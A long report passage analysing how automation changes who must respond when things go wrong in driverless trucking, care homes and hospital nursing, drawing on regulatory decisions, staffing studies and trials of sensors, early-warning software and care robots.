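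| Make a small repair | The driver | A crew that travels to the truck |
| Warn traffic after a stop | The driver puts out triangles | Flashing beacons on the cab |
| Help injured people after a crash | The driver, whom state laws require to give reasonable help | Remote staff can phone for an ambulance, but only passers-by can give first aid before it arrives |

The task in the last row has no technical substitute. After a crash on a busy road, another motorist will probably stop to help, but at 3 a.m. in West Texas the truck may have hit the only other vehicle for miles.

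A person in the cab would be a good backup for most of the tasks in the table, which allow minutes to act. Companies are right that an observer can't reliably protect against sudden failures, since someone who has spent hours watching a machine that needed no help would be a poor backup for a steering fault at 65 miles an hour. That argument does not apply to the tasks that allow more time.

### Reaching a safe stop

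An automated truck monitors itself for faults, such as a failed sensor, and its surroundings for conditions it cannot handle, such as thick fog. When it detects either, it chooses the best stopping place it can still reach. If one camera is dirty, it may continue to a terminal or take the next exit, but a serious brake fault may force it to stop on the shoulder, and a loss of steering may force it to stop in its lane. Trucks designed for this work have duplicate braking, steering and power systems, so that a single fault does not prevent them from stopping. Once stopped, the truck sets its brakes, switches on its warning lights and alerts remote staff, who send a crew.

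A truck often has little room on the shoulder. An Interstate shoulder is usually ten feet wide, and a truck is eight and a half feet wide without its mirrors. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) allows a truck to be up to 122 inches wide with its beacons, two inches wider than a ten-foot shoulder. Some bridges and many roadworks have no usable shoulder, and the ground beyond the pavement may not hold a 40-ton truck. A good stopping system therefore needs a current map of places to stop, and the operator should close a route when roadworks remove too many of them.

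How long a stopped truck stays on a remote road depends on the crew's travel time. Fort Worth to El Paso is about 600 miles, much of it through thinly populated country. Keeping every point within an hour of a crew driving at 60 miles an hour takes five crews, one every 120 miles, or 15 crew shifts a day to cover three shifts. A driver needs about one shift to cover the route, so if 100 trucks use it daily, the crews add back 15 percent of the labour that automation saved. If only ten trucks use it, the 15 crew shifts exceed the ten driver shifts saved.

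The cost of backup depends far more on route length than on the number of trucks. A small fleet can afford backup only by sharing crews with other companies or paying a towing firm to be on call. A buyer offered driverless trucks on a quiet route at a low price should ask where the backup crews are.

Automation lengthens only some stops, because a truck with a driver may also wait hours for a tow. Suppose a driver could fix half of all stops in 20 minutes and the rest need a crew that takes three hours to arrive and finish. The average stop lasts 100 minutes with a driver and 180 without, which is 80 percent longer. Crews that arrive sooner would reduce the time lost, as would trucks designed to avoid the small faults a driver used to fix. Neither measure would be enough in an ice storm, which could stop every truck on the route in the same hour.

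### The warning triangles

Until recently, US law on stopped trucks was written for trucks with someone on board who could get out. The driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. On an ordinary two-way road, one goes ten feet from the truck, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. On a divided motorway, all three go behind the truck, the farthest 200 feet back. If a curve or hilltop within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver places a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

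A truck with no one aboard cannot set out the warning triangles or flares that federal rules require when a truck stops on the road. In 2023 Waymo, which was then developing trucks, and Aurora asked FMCSA, the federal truck safety regulator, to let automated trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. By law, FMCSA can grant an exemption only if the alternative would probably be at least as safe as following the rule. The agency denied the request in December 2024.

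The companies had submitted two studies. Waymo paid for one at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, in which 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. In its reasons for refusing, FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the agency found several weaknesses:

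- Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes, spread over eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. Slightly more drivers responded to beacons than to triangles overall, but fewer did in five of the eight.
- On the test track, 9 of 12 drivers detected the truck with beacons after a daytime curve, while all 12 detected the one with triangles.
- Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself.
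- People had parked the trucks and switched on the beacons. Nobody had shown that an automated truck would do so in time.
- The companies wanted the exemption for the whole industry, with freedom to vary the design of the beacons.

The result at the curve is weaker evidence against the beacons than it looks. If drivers could see both devices equally well, all three misses would fall on the beacon side by chance about one time in nine. But the companies had to show that beacons were as safe, and a test with 12 drivers could not have shown that either.

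Curves matter so much because the beacon sits on the cab, some 55 feet ahead of the trailer's rear end. A driver approaching a stopped truck therefore has to see farther to get the same warning from the beacon as from a triangle behind the truck. At 65 miles an hour, a car takes nearly three seconds to travel from the farthest motorway triangle to the beacon. That matters little on a straight road at night, where a driver can see the beacon from much farther off. Near a blind curve, with a triangle 500 feet back, that takes almost six seconds, and the curve may hide the beacon until the driver is close to the truck.

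Aurora sued. In October 2025 FMCSA granted a three-month waiver that other operators of Level 4 trucks could also use, and the suit was dismissed later that month, according to Land Line. This time the agency specified the equipment, requiring amber beacons at least 100 inches above the ground with redundant power. The trucks had to light them within ten minutes of stopping, stay mainly on Interstates and carry no hazardous cargo. Companies had to report any crash within five days. The waiver also barred states from enforcing conflicting rules on interstate trucks. FMCSA kept renewing it, and Kodiak signed up as well.

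Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) describes Aurora's new evidence from the first three months of the waiver. In that time, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and lit their beacons for a total of nearly ten hours, with no malfunctions and no collisions involving the stopped trucks. Aurora also resubmitted the two studies from 2022. By April 2026, no company had reported a crash under the waivers.

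*U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Trucks must light the beacons within five minutes, and operators must report every year. The agency concluded that the studies, the new data and the conditions together met the test. It also counted the benefit to drivers, who would not have to walk into traffic. In 2024 it had declined to count that benefit because the companies wanted beacons for trucks with no driver. The new exemption covers automated trucks with or without a person aboard, so the benefit applies to some of them, but it does not help motorists who come upon an empty truck.

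### What ten hours of flashing can show

The automated trucks lit their beacons without a reported fault during the ten hours, which answers one of the objections from 2024. The ten hours show almost nothing about collisions. By the rule of three, ten hours without a crash show only that crashes happen less often than about once every three hours, a rate higher than anyone feared.

If a vehicle hits a truck parked behind triangles once in every 10,000 hours, showing that beacons are no worse would take about 30,000 hours of flashing without a crash. Aurora's trucks flash their beacons for one hour in every 50,000 miles, so they would have to drive 1.5 billion miles. A fleet of 3,000 trucks driving 100,000 miles a year each would need five years, the whole length of the exemption.

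Near misses would give an answer sooner. The trucks' sensors can record how far away each approaching vehicle slows down or changes lanes, and how many brake hard at the last moment. FMCSA could ask for these records and compare them with the same data for trucks that use warning triangles, especially near curves. Under the waiver, companies already had to report how often their beacons came on, for how long, where and why. But they could ask FMCSA to keep the data confidential, so outside researchers may not be able to check the agency's conclusions.

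OOIDA, which represents small trucking businesses, objected that the studies did not cover the range of curves, hills, weather, trailers and emergencies that trucks meet. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) quotes the association on failures of complex systems: "In trucking, that is exactly when human drivers matter most." According to Land Line, OOIDA had earlier complained that the companies offered no backup warning if the lights failed, whereas triangles and flares do not depend on such technology. Redundant power helps if one supply fails, but not after a fire or when the truck is lying on its side.

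Aurora replies that wind can blow triangles away and that beacons come on long before a driver could walk 200 feet. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a police union, agrees that beacons make a stopped truck easier to see. On a straight Interstate, beacons are probably at least as good as triangles, and better in the first minutes of a stop. The evidence still weakly favours triangles near blind curves, where the 2025 waiver did not forbid stopping. An operator can reduce the risk by programming its trucks to avoid stopping within 500 feet of a curve or hilltop when possible, and by sending crews first to trucks that do stop there.

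FMCSA has also been running its own study of warning devices. It was still seeking comments on the plan around the turn of 2026, according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force behind warning device study* (2026). Waiting for the results would have given the agency better evidence, but it would also have meant keeping people in cabs or prolonging the three-month waivers.

### How many miles would settle the safety question

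Crashes involving large trucks killed about 5,500 people in the United States in 2023, when large trucks drove roughly 330 billion miles, or about one death for every 60 million miles. At that rate, an average human-driven truck would cover 440,000 miles, Aurora's total by June, without a death more than 99 times out of 100. That total is therefore too small to show whether Aurora's system is excellent or mediocre.

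If each death is treated as a separate crash, the rule of three requires about 180 million miles without a death, some 400 times Aurora's total, to show that driverless trucks are no worse than average. A fleet of 200 trucks would take nine years to drive that far, and a fleet of 3,000 would take about seven months. Showing that driverless trucks are a fifth safer than average would take nearly 9 billion miles, or 29 years for the larger fleet. These figures are minimums because Interstates are safer per mile than the average road. If the death rate on Interstates is half the average, the distances double.

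Driverless trucks can be judged much sooner on lesser crashes, which are more common. Police record crashes involving about half a million large trucks a year, or one truck for every 650,000 miles or so. Even if Aurora's 440,000 miles included no such crash, an average truck would go that far without one about half the time. After 2 million miles without one, the company could reasonably claim to be better than average at avoiding ordinary crashes, but not fatal ones, which may have different causes, such as failing to recognise a stopped car at night.

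### The dispute over launching now

Companies cannot test their trucks for hundreds of millions of driverless miles before they launch, so they rely on simulation, track tests, supervised driving and the safety case. Their software doesn't get tired, drink or look at a phone, and they argue that delay would allow preventable crashes if the trucks turn out to be safer than people. That is a strong argument for launching with a few trucks, but a weaker one for expanding to thousands before there is enough evidence of their safety.

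Koopman, who studies self-driving safety, accepts that road miles alone cannot prove safety before a launch. He helped write UL 4600, a standard that asks developers for a safety case and requires independent assessors to examine it, but no federal rule makes truck companies follow it. Overdrive's *OOIDA warns against driverless-truck-tech 'self-certification,' part of new bill* (2026) reports that Congress has been considering a bill that OOIDA says could let companies certify their own driverless heavy trucks. American vehicle makers already certify that their products meet federal standards, but no federal standard yet defines how well software must drive. Lockridge's *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy includes plans for driverless-truck regulations, safety standards and interstate freight corridors.

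Until then, much of the regulation falls to the states, whose rules differ widely. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to obtain state authorisation and tell first responders how to deal with the vehicles. California barred even tests of heavy automated trucks until August 2026, when it issued its first permits to companies including Aurora and Kodiak. Its 2025 draft rules would have required a company to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver before testing with an empty cab, and another 500,000 before starting commercial service. Tests of that length can reveal common faults, but trucks on average travel more than 100 times as far for each death they are involved in.

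The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, have sued California's motor vehicle department over the new rules (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The union had earlier backed bills to require a trained person in every heavy automated truck, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2023 and 2024. The union has an interest in keeping its members' jobs, just as the companies have an interest in removing the cost of a driver. Its safety argument is still worth taking seriously, because a person aboard would close most of the gaps at the roadside. But that person costs as much as a driver, so requiring one in every truck would remove most of the reason to automate.

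A state could instead set a maximum time for a crew to reach any stopped truck and let the company decide how to meet it. Crews along the road would be cheapest on a busy route, but on a quiet one the company might find it cheaper to keep someone in the cab. Unlike a uniform mileage target, this rule would require more of companies on routes where help is far away.

### Japan's rule for sending somebody

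Japan has a strong reason to automate freight. Since April 2024 it has limited truck drivers' overtime to 960 hours a year, and its government warned that without countermeasures it would lack about a third of the transport capacity it needs by 2030. That estimate assumes shippers keep wasting drivers' time at loading docks, so better scheduling would close part of the gap. The rest will be harder to close by raising pay because the population is ageing.

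Japan has moved more cautiously than Texas. In March 2025 it began reserving a lane on weekday nights for automated trucks with drivers aboard, on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway between Tokyo and Nagoya. That summer T2, a Japanese start-up, began a commercial service between the Tokyo and Osaka regions, also with a driver responsible for the vehicle, and was aiming for Level 4 in the 2027 fiscal year. The government also plans an automated cargo route between Tokyo and Osaka for the mid-2030s, entirely separate from ordinary traffic.

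Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 driverless operation since April 2023. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a trained supervisor, who may monitor vehicles remotely. After a crash, the supervisor must call the emergency services if anyone is hurt and send a designated person to the scene, so the operator needs someone available to go there as well as someone to monitor the vehicles.

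The law does not guarantee that this person will arrive in time, and a distant responder could be a backup in name only. Towns are also much closer together along Japan's main freight corridor than in West Texas, so the duty costs less to meet there. An American haulier can still write the same duty into its contract with a supplier, with a time limit for each stretch of road and unannounced night drills to check that the crew meets it.

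## Elder care and hospital nursing

A stopped truck can usually wait for a crew, but a resident who has fallen or a patient with an infection gets worse with time. In most homes and hospitals, the staff who should respond are already busy with someone else. Most new systems have to do better than these overstretched staff do today.

### What heavy workloads do to patients

In *Hospital nurse staffing and patient mortality, nurse burnout, and job dissatisfaction* (2002), Linda Aiken and colleagues studied surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. For each extra patient in the average nurse's workload, the odds of dying within 30 days were 7 percent higher. Researchers in Canada, Europe, Australia and South Korea have since found the same pattern, according to RCN (2025), a policy brief on the Royal College of Nursing's website. The increases compound, so if 20 in every 1,000 surgical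 patients die when each nurse has four patients, about 26 would die when each nurse has eight.

The odds of "failure to rescue", a death after a patient develops a complication, also rose by 7 percent per extra patient. Early-warning software is meant to prevent these deaths, where survival depends on somebody noticing the complication and acting in time.

Hospitals with too few nurses may also have worse equipment or sicker patients, so comparing days instead of hospitals helps separate out the effect of staffing. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, found that a patient's risk of death rose by about 3 percent for each day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average. A later study by Griffiths and others of more than 600,000 patients put the rise at 8 percent per understaffed day, according to MedPage Today's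 *Insufficient Hospital Nurse Staffing Linked With Higher Risk of Patient Death*. The Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse numbers in 27 hospitals in 2016, which allowed a test closer to an experiment. Each patient taken off the average nurse's workload was associated with about 7 percent lower odds of death. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were about twice the cost of the extra nurses.

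In *Nurse shortages linked to higher mortality in English hospital*, wards short of registered nurses had more deaths and more transfers to intensive care, but wards short of assistants did not. Deaths were also lower where nurses had worked longer at that hospital. These findings suggest that understaffed wards mainly lose skilled observation and judgement, so software that frees nurses from paperwork may do more good than a device that replaces an assistant. Shortages had no detectable effect on reported falls, though staff on a rushed ward may leave more falls unreported.

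### Hours on the floor

Outside hospital, the best-measured harm from having nobody nearby is the time people spend on the floor after a fall. In a study published in 2008, Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne followed 110 people aged over 90 in Cambridge for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 80 percent were unable to get up after at least one fall, and 30 percent lay on the floor for an hour or more. Lying on the floor for a long time was strongly associated with serious injury, hospital admission and a later move into care. Many of these people had call alarms but did not use them.

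An older study in San Francisco looked at people whom ambulance crews found helpless or dead at home. Among those helpless for less than an hour, 12 percent died, compared with 67 percent of those helpless for more than three days. Some of the difference must come from the cause of the collapse, because a severe stroke, for example, can both keep a person on the floor and kill them.

The baseline for judging a fall sensor in a care home depends on how often staff make rounds. If a worker checks every room every two hours and falls happen at random times, a resident who cannot call out waits an hour on average and two at most. A working sensor could cut that to minutes if a worker is free to respond.

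### Who has to respond

Most devices sold to care homes and hospitals detect a problem or pass on a message. Very few can do anything about the problem, so most shorten the wait for help only by letting staff know sooner.

| System | What it does | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Bed or fall sensor | Signals that someone has left the bed or fallen | A worker in the building, within minutes |
| Early-warning score | Flags a patient who may be getting worse | A nurse to examine the patient and a doctor to order treatment |
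| Virtual nurse | Interviews, teaches and watches patients by video | A bedside nurse for anything that needs hands |
| AI phone call | Asks a patient at home about symptoms or medicines | A clinician for worrying answers, and a visitor for unanswered calls |
| Companion device | Talks with a person, gives reminders or offers comfort | A relative or care worker if the person is unwell |
| Lifting aid | Takes some of a person's weight | The worker operating it |

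### Sensors and the night shift

Bed sensors may be pressure pads, strips under the mattress that pick up movement and breathing, or cameras and radar on the wall. Wearable detectors detect the jolt of a fall. In 2012 Fabio Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published methods for wearable detectors on recordings of 29 real falls and found that they caught 57 percent on average. Each method raised between 3 and 85 false alarms during a day of ordinary wear. Detectors have improved, but many developers still test them on volunteers who fall onto mats, so buyers should ask for results from real falls among frail people.

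A correct alert may still come too late to prevent a fall, because an unsteady person can fall within seconds of standing up and a worker at the far end of the corridor needs a minute or more to arrive. That may be why a randomised trial of bed alarms on 16 wards of an American hospital, published by Ronald Shorr and colleagues in 2012, found no significant reduction in falls, although staff used the alarms far more often. A bed sensor can more reliably shorten the time a person spends on the floor after a fall.

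It does that only if the worker is free. Suppose one person looks after 40 residents for a ten-hour night, and each bed sensor gives two alerts. If each alert takes five minutes, including the walk, the 80 alerts take 400 minutes. If 15 residents also need turning or changing twice, at eight minutes a time, that adds 240 minutes. The total is 640 minutes of work in a 600-minute night. The table compares this with two other ways of using the sensors.

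| Arrangement | Alerts the worker visits | Minutes spent on alerts | Minutes left after planned care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on all 40 beds, with a visit for every alert | 80 | 400 | None (40 short) |
| Sensors only for the ten residents most likely to fall | 20 | 100 | 260 |
| Sensors on all beds, with a 30-second look by camera before deciding whether to go | 20 | 140 | 220 |

In the first arrangement, callers would wait about five minutes on average even if the worker had no planned care to do, because alerts arrive in clusters. If somebody falls at night about once a fortnight, the worker also answers about 1,100 alerts for every fall, and few people would hurry to all of them. The second arrangement relies on rounds for 30 residents. The third saves time by putting a camera in every bedroom.

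When a sensor is silent, staff can't tell whether the resident is quiet or the sensor is broken. A home that has stopped its rounds would therefore learn of a dead battery only when somebody found the resident in trouble. Staff can check each sensor when they change the bed, and one or two full rounds a night would limit how long a failure could go unnoticed.

### What Japanese homes bought and what they did with it

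Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade, and its most generous grants are for machines that lift or bathe people, but care homes have mostly bought sensors. The Care Work Foundation, a public body, asked 8,955 care providers in October 2025 which devices they used every day. Among residential facilities, 66.7 percent used bed sensors and 9.1 percent used transfer aids, which help move a person between bed and chair, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). Across all services, 1.0 percent used robots that talk with residents.

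A survey by Japan's health ministry (2026), *Research on Improving Productivity in Care Settings*, found monitoring devices in 47.2 percent of residential and overnight services and transfer aids in 15.8 percent. The ministry counted all installed devices, including those not used daily, and it included small group homes and short-stay services. Only about a third of the providers it contacted replied. Despite these differences, both surveys found several times as many homes with monitoring devices as with transfer aids. Of the homes that had bought transfer aids, 18.7 percent no longer used them, compared with 1.8 percent for monitoring devices.

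Homes with monitoring devices changed how they worked at night much more than how many people they employed:

- 40 percent replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition.
- 36 percent made their rounds less often.
- 20 percent had no regular rounds even for residents who needed night visits, and went to them when a sensor responded.
- 3.3 percent cut the number of night staff.

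About three-quarters of the homes said the devices had helped prevent accidents and near misses, but this reflects managers' impressions, not counts of falls. One home told the ministry that some residents set off so many alerts that staff had to keep returning to their rooms, so it bought cameras to let staff look before going.

### Fewer staff where there is technology

Since 2021, Japanese rules have allowed a traditional nursing home with 26 to 60 residents to average 1.6 night workers instead of two. The home must monitor every bed, give every night worker a headset, try the arrangement for at least three months and always have at least one worker present. In the 40-resident example, that worker would sometimes have to handle all 80 alerts alone.

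In 2024 the government began allowing a class of private care homes called specified facilities to have 0.9 care or nursing workers for every three residents, down from the usual one. A home with 60 residents can therefore have 18 full-time workers instead of 20. To qualify, a home must use several kinds of technology, divide up tasks, set up a safety committee and show in a trial that neither care nor working conditions get worse.

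By mid-January 2026, 27 homes had used the 2024 rule allowing lower staffing. Among specified facilities that had not, 39 percent said that using several technologies was difficult, and 38 percent were not considering the lower staffing level. One home that used the rule replaced some of its 16-hour night shifts with eight-hour ones, and its workers could now take naps, but it found it hard to plan shifts with few people on duty at night. The eight homes using the rule that had data on working hours averaged 1.3 hours of overtime a month, compared with 4.7 among homes that receive a bonus for using technology. Eight homes that chose to use the rule are too few to show that it works, and the ministry's summary has no figures on falls or injuries in them. The government's advisers had asked for evidence on residents' safety when the rules changed, according to the ministry's plan for the survey.

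In November 2026 the government's fiscal advisers said surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and higher productivity or pay, according to Fukushi Shimbun's *Fiscal council calls for care fees to reflect actual conditions* (2026). They said homes keep the same number of staff because they lose bonus payments if they reduce it, and asked the government to cut those bonuses and loosen the conditions attached to them. The bonuses may explain part of the result. But a sensor leaves all the lifting, washing and feeding to people, so a home that bought one would have little reason to expect large savings even without the bonuses.

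The ministry has also proposed letting one night worker cover two neighbouring units of a dementia group home, subject to safety conditions, and some members of its advisory council objected (Kaigo News Joint's *One night worker for two dementia units* (2026)). It has drafted criteria for remote areas where homes could have fewer staff, including places with fewer than five people aged 75 or over per square kilometre (Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Draft criteria for care in depopulated areas* (2026)). In June 2026, witnesses warned a parliamentary committee that carelessly easing staffing rules would put a heavier load on the remaining workers (*Fair care insurance* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata).

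The best study of what happened after robots arrived is more encouraging, but it covers homes that kept their staff. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston followed Japanese nursing homes over several years. Homes that adopted robots, especially monitoring devices, later employed more people and kept them longer. They also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure sores. The robots may not have caused all of this, because well-run, growing homes may be more likely to buy them. The results support giving devices to an existing team, but they are weak evidence for what happens when a home buys them to manage with a smaller one.

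### How close robots are to lifting people

Care workers most need a second person when moving someone. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that 115 Korean nursing home workers rated this their heaviest burden in a survey, at 72 points out of 100. Existing transfer aids, such as hoists and powered harnesses that support the worker's back, all need an operator, who notices at once if the machine breaks and can usually lower the resident back onto the bed. The danger comes later if the home has relied on the machine to cut from two workers to one, because one worker cannot do a two-person lift by hand.

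*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIREC, a wheeled humanoid robot at Waseda University in Tokyo, moved a medical dummy from a bed to a wheelchair in a laboratory without human help. Earlier Japanese robots had lifted people, but a carer did parts of the job, such as raising the legs.

The researchers trained the controller by trial and error in a simulation, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. A program rewarded mainly for moving the person towards the wheelchair learned dangerous methods, such as throwing them or carrying them upside down by the ankles. The researchers therefore rewarded it for keeping its arms close to the body and following a rough path. In simulation, it could then handle people 115 to 180 centimetres tall and cope with random shoves.

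The physical demonstration was much more limited. The dummy weighed 15 kilograms, and the robot replayed a movement recorded in simulation without adjusting to what was happening. Results varied between attempts, and some failed. To hold a 50-kilogram person half a metre from its body, each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque, and AIREC's are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, but the researchers say the harder problem is that nobody can yet guarantee the controller will act safely when the situation changes slightly.

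A robot also has no easy way to stop safely while lifting someone. AIREC's stability monitor halts the robot when it is about to lose its balance, which protects the machine but could leave a frightened person hanging in its arms. In a home with one night worker, a lifting robot would need to lower the person gently after a fault or power cut, and the worker would need to be able to free that person alone. The AIREC project aims for a robot that can change a nappy by 2030, according to ifeng's *Care robot lifts an "elderly person" into a wheelchair unaided* (2026). At a Tokyo trade show in October, another care robot folded a T-shirt and packed it in a bag while an employee controlled it remotely (Seo, *Robots that fold laundry, AI that monitors swallowing*, 2026). Laundry is a sensible task to start with because a robot can drop a shirt without hurting anyone.

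### Companions and phone calls

Companion devices have modest benefits. In a trial published in 2017 by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian homes received a robotic seal called PARO, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. PARO improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it outperformed the switched-off seal only in holding people's attention. A home could therefore get much of the benefit from a soft toy, which would still work if its supplier went out of business.

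A robotic seal that stops working causes no physical harm, but a resident with chest pain may tell a talking device before telling any person. The buyer should find out how the device would respond, and whether anyone would notice if a resident stopped talking to it.

AI phone services can call people whom nurses have no time to ring. In South Korea, local governments use CareCall, a service from the technology company Naver, to phone people who live alone, and public workers follow up on worrying answers. Hippocratic AI, an American company, sells a similar service to hospitals. More than 6,000 nurses and doctors played patients in about 307,000 test calls, and the latest version gave correct medical advice in 99.4 percent of them. At that rate, a service making 1,000 calls a day would give wrong advice in six of them. Real patients may also be deaf, confused or too polite to mention a symptom,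 and testers may not reproduce these difficulties.

Unanswered calls create the most work. Suppose a service phones 500 people a day, 50 do not answer, and repeat calls reach 40 of those. Somebody has to visit the other ten. At 40 minutes each, the visits take almost seven hours, so the service needs about one full-time visitor for every 500 people. Without one, the service knows who did not answer but cannot check whether they have fallen.

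### Early-warning software in hospitals

Early-warning programs combine measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results into a score that is supposed to rise before a patient collapses. Their accuracy varies widely. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis score from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The score flagged 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic has since rebuilt the model.

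Of 1,000 such patients, about 70 would have sepsis. The score would flag 23 of them, along with about 160 people without it. At ten minutes each, checking the flagged patients would take a nurse around 30 hours. Staff would have to notice the other 47 sepsis cases without the software, and might be slower to do so if they trusted a low score.

Someone still has to act on a more accurate score. On eight wards at a St Louis hospital, Thomas Bailey and colleagues sent alerts to the nurse in charge. The program identified high-risk patients, but the alerts did not affect deaths or transfers to intensive care. In a later trial at the same hospital, alerts went to a rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient. Hospital stays were about a day shorter, but deaths and transfers did not change.

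The Californian health system Kaiser Permanente built a more complete response. Specially trained nurses at a central site reviewed each alert, then phoned a rapid response nurse in the hospital, who went to the patient and worked out a plan with the doctor. In 2020 Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported results from 19 hospitals that had adopted the system one after another. Patients who triggered an alert were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients treated before their hospital had the system in place. The study was not randomised, and Kaiser's hospitals already had rapid response teams. A hospital that bought only the software would lack the nursing staff, which was the more expensive part of what Kaiser tested.

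The strongest randomised evidence comes from CONCERN, a program that warns the whole team when nurses' behaviour suggests they are worried about a patient. It detects patterns such as checking a patient more often than the rules require, writing extra notes or holding back a medicine. In a 2025 study, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 61,000 hospital stays. Patients on units with the system had a 36 percent lower risk of death at any given time and left hospital sooner. They were also 25 percent more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, probably because staff acted on the warnings, so hospitals using the system also need enough intensive care beds and staff.

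The CONCERN score depends on nurses having time to make extra checks on patients who worry them. If a ward cuts its nursing staff, nurses make fewer of these checks, so the score has less information when patients most need it. Software that automatically records vital signs and writes notes could also remove this information, because the records would no longer show which patients had worried a nurse. Hospitals that buy both kinds of software should retest the score after automating their records.

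### Nurses on a screen

A virtual nurse works from a control room and appears on a screen by the bed, typically to take a new patient's history, explain medicines before discharge and answer questions. Another version, the remote sitter, watches several patients on video and speaks to anyone who tries to get up. Neither can catch a falling patient or turn someone in bed. Like bed alarms, remote sitters cannot physically stop a fall, but they can dismiss a false alarm and may persuade the patient to sit down.

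Most published results on virtual nursing come from single hospital systems that compared the months before and after introducing it. Bedside nurses' views are less favorable than those results. In a 2024 study, Jane Muir and colleagues surveyed 880 nurses at American hospitals that used virtual nurses. More than half said virtual nursing had not reduced their workload, and about one in ten said it had increased their workload. The closest thing to a large trial of remote expertise took place in 30 Brazilian intensive care units, where a specialist joined the local team's daily rounds by video. The video rounds did not shorten patients' stays or reduce deaths.

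Whether virtual nursing helps patients depends mainly on how the hospital uses the time it saves. Suppose a bedside nurse has six patients in a 12-hour shift, or two hours for each, and a virtual nurse takes over 90 minutes of paperwork and teaching. If the bedside nurse keeps six patients, each gains 15 minutes. If the hospital adds a seventh, each gets slightly less time than before, and Aiken's finding about workload applies again.

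Remote nurses also depend on the ward's power and internet connection, so a ward that has replaced a bedside nursing job with a remote one needs someone it can call in when the link fails.

### What workers, residents and families want

Nurses' unions want minimum staffing levels in place before hospitals rely on software, and British Columbia has begun to set them. *One More Patient, One More Life*, from the province's nurses' union, reports that nurses on medical and surgical wards there had five patients on average and said they could safely care for about four. The study it cites, *Are minimum nurse-to-patient staffing ratios needed in hospitals?* (2025), also found more missed care where nurses had more patients. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in 2024, and 60 percent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when using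 AI. Distrustful members may have been more likely to answer. Their concern is still reasonable, because the workload research shows how patients could suffer if a hospital used software to justify fewer nurses.

In September 2026, an association of Japanese welfare providers told the health ministry that about half of its members' nursing homes were running at a loss, and asked for continued help with buying technology (Fukushi Shimbun's *Calls for higher basic care fees* (2026)). Kenri Ando, who runs homes in Hokkaido, has introduced AI but wants to keep "the high-quality care that only people can provide", according to News On Japan's *AI Manages Sleep and Bowel Movements*.

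When Ando visited Denmark, a researcher showed him a wristband that detects falls. It met all its technical requirements, but hardly anyone wore it. The researcher's father refused because he feared people would think he couldn't get up by himself. Such a device misses every fall by people who don't wear it, and developers rarely count those people when they calculate error rates.

In a survey reported by The Korea Daily, 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community most wanted machines in their homes to help with safety in the bathroom and at night. They worried that the devices would be hard to use (41 percent), that robots would touch them (32 percent) and that fewer people would come to see them (30 percent). A care home can address the last worry by committing to a minimum number of visits, which is easier to check than a promise that technology will free up time for residents.

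Families sometimes want more surveillance than the nursing home does. Several US states, starting with Texas in 2001, let residents or their representatives put a camera in the room, usually with any roommate's consent. A relative who suspects neglect may see the camera as protection, but the resident has to undress in front of it. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to agree or refuse, so the home should find out what they accepted earlier in life and try a pressure sensor before a camera.

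For consent to be real, residents must also have another way to stay safe if they refuse. A resident who refuses a sensor needs someone to check on them at night, and a home that has cut its night staff because of the sensors cannot offer that.

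## Rural medicine

An understaffed care home usually still has someone in the building, but a rural clinic may have nobody nearby who could catch a wrong diagnosis. The risk grows as the software does more on its own, from advising a clinician to reading images, renewing prescriptions or, if current plans succeed, managing heart disease between visits.

### Advice to a clinical officer

In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care after three years of study and a supervised year as interns. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult, which checks their notes as they write but leaves every decision to them. A green light means the tool has found no problem, a yellow light offers advice that the officer can ignore, and a red light opens a warning that the officer must read before continuing.

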